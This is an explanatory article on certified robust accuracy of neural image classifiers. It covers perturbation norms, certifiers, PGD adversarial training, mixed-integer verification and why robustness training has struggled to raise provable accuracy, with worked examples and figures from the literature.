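# Certified robust accuracy of neural classifiers, and why robustness training has struggled to raise it

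## What certified robust accuracy measures

Certified robust accuracy (CRA) is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no change to the input up to a stated size would alter the label. Researchers apply it mostly to neural networks that classify images.

Many trained networks change their answer when someone adds a perturbation too small to see. Researchers have proposed many defences, but many of these withstood the attacks available at the time and then failed against stronger or better-tuned ones (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). Certified robust accuracy relies on proofs, which cover every perturbation in the stated range, including those from attacks that nobody has yet devised.

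CRA has stayed well below ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports 91.27% accuracy for a seven-layer network after ordinary training. For the same type of network, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a CRA of 35.84% when every pixel value may move by up to 8/255 of its range. That was the best figure in the paper's comparison for networks built from the usual ReLU units.

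### Scores, layers and margins

An image classifier takes an image x as a list of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. It returns one score for each of C classes, written f₁(x), …, f_C(x). The predicted label F(x) is the class with the highest score.

Most of the networks discussed here are feed-forward ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a vector of constants, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every entry of the result. The last layer omits the ReLU and outputs the scores. Since a ReLU either passes a value through unchanged or replaces it with zero, the network is linear within each of a very large number of small regions and bends where the regions meet. These bends let the network represent complicated functions, but they also make it hard to determine exactly what the network does across a whole neighbourhood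 of an image.

The margin at an image x with true label y is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x, y) = f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x)

A positive margin means that the classifier labelled the image correctly. Some works, including the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), define the margin using the predicted class instead of the true one, so it is never negative. The two definitions agree only on images the classifier labels correctly.

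A large margin alone is not evidence of robustness. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes every margin ten times larger but doesn't change the label the network gives any image. Robustness also depends on how quickly the margin can fall as the image changes.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

An adversarial example is an input with a small perturbation chosen to make the classifier err. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a quick way to produce one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their method computes how the training loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph.

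Larger steps cause far more errors. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a step of 0.25 raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. People can still easily read digits altered by that much.

To prove anything about small perturbations, one has to fix what "small" means. Researchers use two measures in most of this work:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A limit of ε lets every pixel move by up to ε at once.
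- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A limit of ε acts as a budget that the pixels share.

The inputs within distance ε of an image form a ball of radius ε around it. For an image with only two pixels, the ℓ∞ ball would be a square and the ℓ2 ball a circle. Either ball only roughly approximates the set of images that look the same to a person. For example, an image shifted sideways by a few pixels looks the same but usually lies far outside both balls.

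### Local robustness and certifiers

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a classifier F as ε-locally robust at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x, whether or not F(x) is the true label.

An attack searches the ball for a point that the classifier labels differently. Finding one proves that the classifier is not robust there, but a failed search doesn't show whether it is robust, because no search can cover the ball. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows up to 17 levels for each 8-bit value, so the ball can contain up to about 10^3780 such images.

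A certifier tries to prove that no input in the ball changes the label. In *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, Li, Xie and Li (2020) formulate this as a minimization problem, which is to find, for each wrong class, the smallest lead that the correct class has over it anywhere in the ball. If all of these minimum leads are above zero, the label cannot change. To prove this, a certifier only needs to compute a lower bound on each minimum and check that every bound is positive. If a bound is negative, either the ball contains an adversarial example or the bound was too loose to rule one out.

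A certifier is sound if it certifies only inputs where the classifier is locally robust, and complete if it certifies all such inputs. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) defines the same properties for a radius R, which is sound if no point within R changes the label, and complete if any larger radius includes a point that does. Neither property is worth much alone, because a program can be sound by never issuing a certificate or complete by certifying every input.

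Sound and complete procedures exist for ReLU networks, but their running time can grow exponentially with network size. Practical certifiers therefore use incomplete methods, or run a complete method under a time limit. Some certificates hold only with a stated high probability, such as 99.9%.

The meaning of "verifier" varies. Brau and colleagues use it for a tool that takes a network, an input and a radius and either establishes robustness or returns "unknown". They call a model certifiable if it comes with a program that returns a safe radius for each input. Either a verifier or a certifiable model can give the yes-or-no answer at radius ε that CRA requires.

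### The formula

Mangal and colleagues attach the certifier to the classifier, so that the combination returns a pair: a label, and a 1 if the certifier succeeded or a 0 if it did not. Write F̃(x) for this pair. On a test set of k images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ,

CRA = (1/k) · Σᵢ 1[ F̃(xᵢ) = (yᵢ, 1) ]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An image counts only if its label is right and it has a certificate.

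The check on the label is necessary because a certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable. As Brau and colleagues point out, if a model is confidently wrong at an input, its certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong nearby. The certificate cannot include correctness because the true label is unknown when the model is in use. For example, if a network labels a photograph of a cat "dog" by a wide margin, a sound certifier can still certify that prediction.

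A classifier that returns "dog" for every input is locally robust everywhere, at any radius, so a certifier could verify its robustness on the entire test set. But CRA counts only inputs that are also classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally frequent classes, this classifier's CRA would be 10%, the same accuracy as random guessing.

Mao and colleagues and Melis and colleagues call CRA "certified accuracy", and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "verified robust accuracy". Mao and colleagues define the measure as the ratio of certifiably robust samples. They need no separate condition on correctness because they call a classifier robust at an image only if every perturbed version receives the true label, so misclassified images don't count. Where a paper defines robustness by the network's own prediction, counting certificates without checking correctness overstates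 CRA.

Another measure is the share of certified predictions that are correct. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which studies angle prediction and accepts errors of up to 10°, reports scores near 100% on this measure for every method it compares. But at a radius of 0.15 pixels, the share of the whole test set that is both certified and correct is 95% for its own method, 39% for one alternative and 2% for another. This measure cannot replace CRA because a method can score near 100% on it while certifying very few inputs.

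### The order of the four accuracies

For a given network, test set, norm and radius, clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the network labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still labels correctly after a particular attack. True robust accuracy is the share on which it is both correct and locally robust, whether or not anyone can prove that robustness.

These stand in a fixed order, which follows from comparing the sets of images that each one counts. With a sound certifier, every certified and correctly labelled image is also a robust and correctly labelled one, so CRA cannot exceed true robust accuracy. At a robust image the ball contains no adversarial example, so any attack that stays inside the ball must fail there, and the image counts towards accuracy under attack as well. Finally, an image that the network gets wrong without any attack does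 not count as surviving one. Hence:

CRA ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

Only the inequality on the left requires the certifier to be sound. If the certifier is unsound, as several published ones have turned out to be, the reported CRA can exceed true robust accuracy and is not a guarantee. A CRA higher than the accuracy under attack therefore means that the certifier is unsound or that the two figures refer to different balls or different images.

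Researchers want to know a network's true robust accuracy, but they usually cannot compute it for networks of useful size, so they estimate it from above and below. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) describes attacks as overestimating robustness and certified robust accuracy (CRA) as underestimating it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) adopts CRA as an "efficient, yet conservative, proxy" for the true figure. Li and colleagues add that the two estimates would be equal if the tools were perfect, since an attack that found an adversarial example whenever one existed would amount to a complete verifier.

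The ordering fails if the figures have different denominators. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) computes robustness under attack over only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, but certified accuracy over all inputs, so part of the gap between its two columns is ordinary classification error. The paper warns readers about the different denominators.

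### Example: where 57 points go

Suppose a laboratory tests a network on 1,000 images at a fixed norm and radius. The numbers in this example are invented, and the laboratory could not normally know one of them.

| Group of images | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct label | 820 |
| Correct label, survives an attack | 600 |
| Correct label, truly robust | 560 |
| Correct label, truly robust, certified | 430 |
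| Wrong label, certified | 30 |

The certifier issued 460 certificates, but 30 of them are for images that the network labels wrongly throughout the ball. Certified robust accuracy (CRA) excludes these, so it is 43% rather than 46%.

The other 57 points divide into three parts:

- **Error, 18 points.** The network mislabels 180 images without any perturbation.
- **Fragility, 26 points.** The network labels 260 images correctly, but some perturbation within the radius changes the label.
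- **Unproved robustness, 13 points.** On 130 images the network is correct and robust, and the certifier fails to prove it.

Each part has a different remedy. A more accurate network reduces the error. Fragility shrinks only if training moves the boundary between classes further from the images. Unproved robustness depends on the certifier and on how easy the network is to analyse, so it can change even when the network does not. If the laboratory switched to a tighter certifier that proved 500 of the 560 robust images, CRA would rise to 50% without any change to the network's weights. *Cascading Robustness Verification* makes this point about CRA in general, and adds that CRA can also drop when the verifier uses a different kind of bound from the one used in training.

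In practice the laboratory does not know that 560 images are robust. It knows only that 820 were classified correctly, 600 withstood the attack and 430 were certified. Errors therefore account for 18 points, and the attack broke another 22. The 17 points between 43% and 60% are undecided. In fact, 4 of those points are fragile images that the attack missed, and 13 are robust images without a proof. Stronger attacks and tighter certifiers both narrow the undecided range.

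Published results allow the same breakdown. Melis and colleagues report clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack (a widely used set of strong attacks) and certified accuracy for networks they trained for certification. Subtracting each figure from the one before it gives the following, in percentage points.

| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Error | Broken by attack | Undecided | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
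| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15 | 4.21 | 0.66 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 20.79 | 10.82 | 3.31 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.31 | 17.00 | 0.85 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 59.94 | 8.92 | 2.95 | 28.19 |

A perfect certifier would raise the certified accuracy of these networks by at most 3.31 points in any row. Most of the loss is error on unperturbed images, and on CIFAR-10 the difficulty of the images accounts for only a small part of it. The same type of network has an error of 8.73% after ordinary training, based on the accuracy that Mao and colleagues report. At radius 8/255, the training that made the network certifiable therefore added roughly 38 of the 46 points of error.

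A network trained only to resist attacks has low CRA mainly because the verifier cannot decide most images. Melis and colleagues started from such a network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its clean accuracy is 88.67% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 72.41%, both higher than the certifiable network's. They estimate its CRA at about zero, so nearly all the images that withstand AutoAttack are undecided. The estimate is extrapolated from ten images, none of which the verifier could decide within 1,000 seconds.

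### A linear classifier certified by hand

For a linear classifier the certificate is a matter of school geometry. Take two classes and let the margin between them be

s(x) = w·x + b

with one weight for each pixel. The classifier chooses one class when s is positive and the other when it is negative. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this change is at most ‖w‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ in size, so the sign cannot flip while ‖δ‖₂ is below

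R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

This is the margin divided by the norm of the weights, the certified radius that *Getting a-Round Guarantees* gives for the linear case.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (0.9, 0.3), and the classifier has w = (3, −4) and b = 1. The score is 2.7 − 1.2 + 1 = 2.5. The weights have Euclidean length 5, so the certified radius is 2.5/5 = 0.5. The certificate is sound, since no smaller change to the image can bring the score to 0, and complete, since no larger radius is possible. Moving the image by exactly 0.5 straight towards the boundary gives (0.6, 0.7), where the score is 1.8 − 2.8 + 1 = 0.

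Under the ℓ∞ norm, the worst perturbation moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 7 here, so the safe radius for the same classifier and image becomes 2.5/7, or about 0.36. With more than two classes, the same calculation is repeated for each rival class, using the difference between its weight vector and that of the predicted class, and the smallest radius is the certificate.

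For a linear classifier, CRA equals true robust accuracy because every robust prediction can be certified, but both can still be low. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7 on MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images perturbed by an ℓ∞ step of 0.25. For a linear model, their attack finds the worst point in the ball exactly, so the images still classified correctly are those that the hand calculation would certify. CRA at that radius is therefore about 1%. Of the 99 points lost, 1.6 come from images the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation, and the rest come from images it gets wrong only when they are perturbed.

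Small changes to individual pixels can add up to a large change in the score because an image has many pixels. If each pixel changes by at most ε, the weights have average size m, and the image has n pixels, the worst perturbation shifts the score by εmn. A classifier that relies on many faint cues can be accurate on clean images and still have a small margin compared with the total size of its weights.

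A deep network has no single vector w to divide by, because its effective weights change from one linear region to the next, and a ball of ordinary size can cross many regions. Certification methods for networks therefore replace the exact division with a bound, and robust inputs that the bound is too loose to certify remain unproved.

### Test sets and radii

Researchers report CRA on a few standard image datasets at customary radii. Mao et al. and Melis et al. use the ℓ∞ radii below, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the ℓ2 radii.

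| Test set | Images | ℓ∞ radii | ℓ2 radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes, 28×28, grey | 0.1, 0.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Objects and animals, 10 classes, 32×32, colour | 2/255, 8/255 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
| TinyImageNet | Photographs, 200 classes, 64×64, colour | 1/255 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes, larger, colour | – | 36/255, 1 |

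The fractions come from 8-bit images, which store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255 of the range. Li and colleagues found no smaller radius in the literature on these image sets. The number given for a radius also depends on the pixel scale. The 0.007 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on GoogLeNet is one step after that network converts the image, but one step is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

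The MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets each contain 10,000 images, so a CRA near 40% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Melis and colleagues improve on the best earlier ReLU networks by an average of 0.37 points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Networks tested on the same images share some of the sampling error, but differences of that size should still be interpreted cautiously.

CRA figures at different radii are not comparable, even for a single network. One of the networks that Hu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 85.0% and a CRA of 73.2% at ℓ2 radius 36/255, 58.8% at 72/255 and 43.3% at 108/255. Which of two networks is more robust can also depend on the radius. AOL, an earlier design in the same comparison, has a lower CRA than this network at the smallest radius (64.0%) but a higher one at the largest (49.0%).

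The choice of radius also influences how researchers train their networks. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two usual radii, 36/255 and 1. Their largest network reached a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a CRA of 41.2% when trained for a radius of 36/255, and 41.0% and 22.4% when trained for a radius of 1.

Figures for different norms are even harder to compare, because the balls have different shapes. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows a single pixel value to change by 36/255 if no others change, which is 18 times what an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 permits. If the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, each can change by only about 0.65/255, less than a third of the ℓ∞ limit. Neither ball contains the other, so neither certificate implies the other. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of about 111/255 to cover every perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball of radius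 2/255. The intrusion-detection paper *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* compares ℓ∞ attacks with ℓ2 certificates of the same numerical radius, and describes the result as a consistency check, not as proof that the certificates cover those attacks.

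## Adversarial training and the difficulty of certifying its networks, from 2013

Two groups independently began the systematic study of adversarial examples. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that went online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to alter malicious inputs until widely used classifiers, including support vector machines and neural networks, no longer detected them. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and, according to Brau and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial examples". Szegedy's group also found that the same adversarial example often fools several classifiers, even ones with different architectures or trained on different subsets of the data.

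Training on adversarial examples was an obvious remedy, but impractical at first. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that Szegedy's group had to solve a computationally intensive optimization problem to find each example. The one-step method that Goodfellow's group introduced in 2014 needs only one gradient per image, which made such training practical.

Researchers also proposed other defences, such as filters that simplify the image and detectors that flag suspicious inputs. Such a defence can stop an attack without removing the adversarial examples. For example, if it rounds every pixel value before classification, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. A larger change within the allowed radius may still flip the label. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes this problem,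 gives attack techniques for three types of it, and uses them to circumvent seven of the nine defences it examines from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference.

### Training against a strong attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began with the guarantee they wanted and derived the training method from it. They posed training as a problem with two levels:

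min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, S for the set of allowed perturbations (an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε in the experiments), and L for the loss, which is high when the network gives the true label y a low score. E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding the worst perturbation of each image. The outer minimization is the problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even at that perturbation. If the true inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no perturbation in the ball can fool the network on that image.

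Finding the exact inner maximum is intractable for most deep networks, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around the image.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has moved more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit.
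5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and return the last image.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) )

where Π is the operation that returns the image to the ball. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues corresponds to a single step of size ε from the original image.

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the output of PGD and then updates the weights as usual. Danskin's theorem supports this method. When the loss is smooth and has a single worst perturbation, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient at that perturbation. Neither condition strictly holds, because ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD may stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training.

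To test the approximation, they also started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball for five images from each dataset. The runs ended at many different places, but the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

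On CIFAR-10 they used an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and trained with seven PGD steps of size 2/255. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their wide network after three kinds of training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| On one-step examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| On PGD examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The network trained on one-step examples resisted only the one-step attack. It was more accurate on images altered by that attack than on clean ones, but it misclassified every image after 20 steps of PGD. Training on PGD examples produced a network that resisted both attacks and an attack with a different loss (46.8% accuracy), but it lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points.

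MNIST was much easier. With ordinary training, the accuracy of a small convolutional network fell from 99.2% on clean digits to 6.4% under the one-step attack at radius 0.3. After adversarial training with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01, its accuracy was 98.8% on clean digits and 93.2% under one run of the same PGD attack. The first layer of the trained network had become a set of thresholds that filter out small changes to dark pixels. When Mądry and colleagues built such features in by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

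Network size also mattered. A narrower CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples reached 79.4% clean accuracy and 43.7% under 20-step PGD, both below the wide network. The smallest MNIST networks trained this way gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the boundary between classes, which has to go around whole balls around the data points instead of the points alone. Adversarial training therefore worked better in their experiments on large networks, which are also the hardest to verify.

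### Why a low training loss proves nothing

PGD returns one point in the ball, so the loss there can be at most the worst-case loss. A certifier works from the other side and computes a value that the worst-case loss cannot exceed. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out the resulting order:

loss at the PGD point ≤ worst-case loss ≤ provable upper bound

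Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbed inputs that an attack finds. That loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss over all allowed perturbations, so reducing it limits neither the worst-case loss nor the upper bound that a verifier can prove. A certificate requires that upper bound to be low.

A small invented network shows how the first gap arises. It takes an image with a single pixel x, has two ReLU units, and has the margin

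m(x) = 1 − ReLU(x − 0.5) − 10 · ReLU(0.35 − x)

Let the image be x = 0.5 and the radius 0.3, so the pixel can range from 0.2 to 0.8. The margin is 1 at the image, 0.7 at the upper end and −0.5 at the lower end, and every value below 0.25 is an adversarial example. If PGD starts above 0.5, it moves up to 0.8 and stops with a margin of 0.7. If it starts between 0.35 and 0.5, it does not move, because the margin is flat there. It finds an adversarial example only if it starts below 0.35, so a random start fails three times out of four.

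Twenty random starts would reduce the chance of a miss to about 0.3% in this example. But a real image has hundreds or thousands of pixel values, and the useful starting points may fill a far smaller part of the ball. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues lowered their network's accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3% by running PGD for 100 steps from 20 starting points. The procedure gives no indication of when further attempts are pointless.

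An exact verifier can measure how much an attack has missed. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) ran one on an adversarially trained MNIST network at radius 0.3. Accuracy under 40-step PGD was 91.64%, but the verifier showed that true robust accuracy was no higher than 83.83%. PGD had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 7.8% of the test images. This shows that accuracy under a strong attack can be well above true robust accuracy. It does not refute the conjecture about gradient-based attacks, because PGD with more starting points might have found some of the missed examples.

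The second gap, between the worst-case loss and the provable bound, can be wide even if PGD finds the exact worst case. Xiao and colleagues show why with a two-unit example. For a pixel z between 0 and 1, one unit computes 2 + z and the other 2 − z. Both are always positive, so the ReLUs have no effect, and the sum is always 4. A method that bounds each unit separately gets a range of 2 to 3 for the first and 1 to 2 for the second, so it can only bound the sum between 3 and 5.

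If the units are instead 200 + 100z and 200 − 100z, and the network subtracts 396 from their sum, the output is still 4 for every pixel value, but the same method now gives a range from −96 to 104. An attack gets identical results on the two networks, so the adversarial training objective has the same value for both, even though only the first has useful bounds. Because the objective does not favour weights that give useful bounds, a network can be robust while its CRA remains near zero.

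### The cost of an exact answer

A complete verifier avoids loose bounds by computing the exact minimum of the margin over the ball. Katz and colleagues proved that this kind of verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof uses ReLU units to carry out logic. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and 1 − a computes "not a". A network can combine these operations to represent any logical formula, with further units to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. Deciding whether some input makes the network output 1 is then equivalent to deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

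Even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues studied the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, measured by the sum of the absolute pixel changes. They showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it within a factor of 0.99 ln n for a network with n neurons, unless P = NP. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

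These results concern the worst case over all networks, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. The difficulty depends largely on its unstable ReLUs, the units whose input can be negative or positive within the ball. A stable unit behaves the same way for every image in the ball, either passing its input through or outputting zero, so a verifier can replace it with a linear function. An unstable unit can do either, so k of them create up to 2^k cases. Within each case the whole network is linear, and a standard linear program finds the smallest margin.

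In the one-pixel network at radius 0.3, both units are unstable, which gives four combinations of active and inactive units. The units cannot both be active, since that would require a pixel above 0.5 and below 0.35. The other three combinations have minimum margins of 0.7, 1 and −0.5, so the network is not robust at this radius. At radius 0.1, the pixel stays between 0.4 and 0.6, so the second unit is always inactive and only two combinations remain. The smallest margin is then 0.9, which certifies the image.

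Early exact verifiers could handle only small networks. *Reluplex* (2017) presents a solver that extends the simplex method for linear programs to ReLU constraints. Katz and colleagues tested the solver on networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, and it handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. But Xiao and colleagues describe verifying even a small MNIST network with Reluplex as computationally infeasible.

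### Mixed-integer programming and branch and bound

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, expresses the whole verification problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers for such programs already existed.

The verifier first calculates a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input z of every ReLU. If the two bounds show that the unit is stable, it needs no special treatment. For an unstable unit with output y, the program includes a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

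y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

The constraints force y to equal z when a = 1, so the unit is active, and to equal 0 when a = 0. The solver then minimizes the margin over all pixel values in the ball and all settings of the switches. If the minimum is positive, the image is certified. If it is negative, the solution includes the pixel values of an adversarial example.

Solvers use branch and bound to avoid checking all 2^k settings. They begin with a relaxed problem, for example one in which each switch may take any value between 0 and 1. This problem is easy to solve, and its minimum is never above the true one, so if it is positive, the true minimum is too and the solver can stop. Otherwise the solver picks one switch, creates a subproblem for each of its two settings, and bounds each subproblem. It discards any subproblem with a positive bound and continues to split the rest.

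The one-pixel network needs a single split at radius 0.24, if each unit is bounded separately. The pixel now ranges from 0.26 to 0.74. The first unit outputs at most 0.24 and the second at most 0.09, which gives a lower bound on the margin of 1 − 0.24 − 0.9 = −0.14. This proves nothing. Next, split on the second unit:

- Where it is active, the pixel is below 0.35 and the first unit is off, so the margin is at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.
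- Where it is inactive, the margin is at least 1 − 0.24 = 0.76.

Both bounds are positive, so the image is certified.

Tighter initial bounds reduce the later work but take longer to compute. The verifier of Tjeng and colleagues can obtain l and u by solving linear programs, which is slower than interval arithmetic but leaves fewer switches. The number of switches does not fully determine the running time, since Xiao and colleagues found that some problems with few switches still took a long time.

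### Training networks that a verifier can handle

Xiao and colleagues used this verifier to test whether changes in training could make exact verification practical. They began with a small MNIST network of two convolutional layers and one layer of 100 units, trained against PGD at radius 0.1. They then added four measures, one at a time:

- a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights
- setting weights smaller than 0.001 to zero
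- removing ReLUs that were active, or inactive, on fewer than 10% of the training images
- a penalty on unstable ReLUs, which they call RS loss.

For a unit with bounds l and u, the RS loss is −tanh(1 + l · u). If both bounds have the same sign, the product is positive and the loss is close to −1. If l is well below zero and u is well above it, the loss is close to 1. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes units towards being stable, meaning always on or always off. Xiao and colleagues estimate the bounds during training with interval arithmetic, which sometimes classifies a stable unit as unstable but never misses an unstable one.

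Each row in the table below adds one measure to those above it. Accuracies are percentages, and the last column is CRA under the verifier's time limit.

| Training | Unstable ReLUs per image | Solve time (s) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only | 1,517.9 | 2,970.43 | 99.17 | 95.04 | 19.00 |
| Weight penalty | 505.3 | 21.99 | 99.00 | 95.25 | 82.17 |
| Small weights removed | 502.7 | 11.71 | 98.99 | 95.38 | 89.13 |
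| Some ReLUs removed | 278.2 | 6.43 | 98.94 | 95.12 | 91.58 |
| RS loss | 101.0 | 0.49 | 98.68 | 95.13 | 94.33 |

Accuracy under PGD hardly changed, while CRA rose from 19% to 94.33%. So the initial CRA was low because the network was hard to verify, not because it lacked robustness. The first row covers only 100 images, with a time limit of one hour per image instead of two minutes. The verifier certified 19 of them, showed that 4 were misclassified or not robust, and ran out of time on the other 77. At that rate, including setup time, the full test set of 10,000 images would take about 419 days. The network in the last row would take about 15 hours.

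The largest improvement came from the weight penalty, which does not target unstable units directly. Adversarial training already has a similar effect to some extent. For a linear classifier, training against the worst ℓ∞ perturbation acts as a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Xiao and colleagues observed that adversarially trained networks tend to have many weights near zero, but too few for fast verification.

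For the last network in the table, the verifier left 0.05% of the images undecided, so true robust accuracy lies between 94.33% and 94.38%. The verifier achieved this precision on a small network, at a small radius, and on the easiest of the usual test sets.

The problem gets progressively harder in the other settings. Each cell gives the figure without RS loss and then with it, and the other three measures are used in both cases.

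| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Unstable ReLUs | Solve time (s) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 198.3 → 108.4 | 9.41 → 1.13 | 98.40 → 98.10 | 93.14 → 93.14 | 86.45 → 89.79 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 160.9 → 101.5 | 11.80 → 2.78 | 97.75 → 97.33 | 91.64 → 92.05 | 77.99 → 80.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360.0 → 234.3 | 21.75 → 13.50 | 64.64 → 61.12 | 51.58 → 49.92 | 45.53 → 45.93 |
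| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 665.9 → 54.2 | 82.91 → 22.33 | 50.69 → 40.45 | 31.28 → 26.78 | 7.09 → 20.27 |

In the last row, CRA nearly tripled, but clean accuracy fell by about 10 points and accuracy under PGD by 4.5. The share of images on which the verifier ran out of time dropped from 26.4% to 2.5%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to this faster verification. The verification results put the second network's true robust accuracy at no more than 22.74% and the first network's anywhere from 7.09% to 31.28%, so the first may well have been more robust.

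Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs, which would fit what Mądry and colleagues found about network size. If every unit is stable throughout a ball, the network is linear there, and any boundary between two classes that crosses the ball must be flat. Penalizing unstable units makes a network easier to verify by removing bends near the images, but on harder data the network may need those bends to classify the images correctly.

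A larger network did not solve the problem either. Xiao and colleagues trained one with RS loss for MNIST at radius 0.3. Its accuracy under PGD rose to 93.25%, but its CRA on the first 1,000 test images was only 59.60%, because the verifier ran out of time more often. Their CIFAR-10 networks were also far less accurate than networks trained for robustness alone. The small CIFAR-10 network trained at radius 8/255 without RS loss had a clean accuracy of 50.69%, compared with 87.3% for the wide network of Mądry and colleagues.

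### Attacks and verifiers up to 2026

Adversarial training has improved considerably since 2017. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports an accuracy under attack of about 74% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, compared with 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The highest CRA that Melis and colleagues list for ReLU networks at the same radius is 35.84%. The 74% and 35.84% come from different networks, and the 74% is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, but the 38-point difference gives an idea of how far provable results are below empirical ones.

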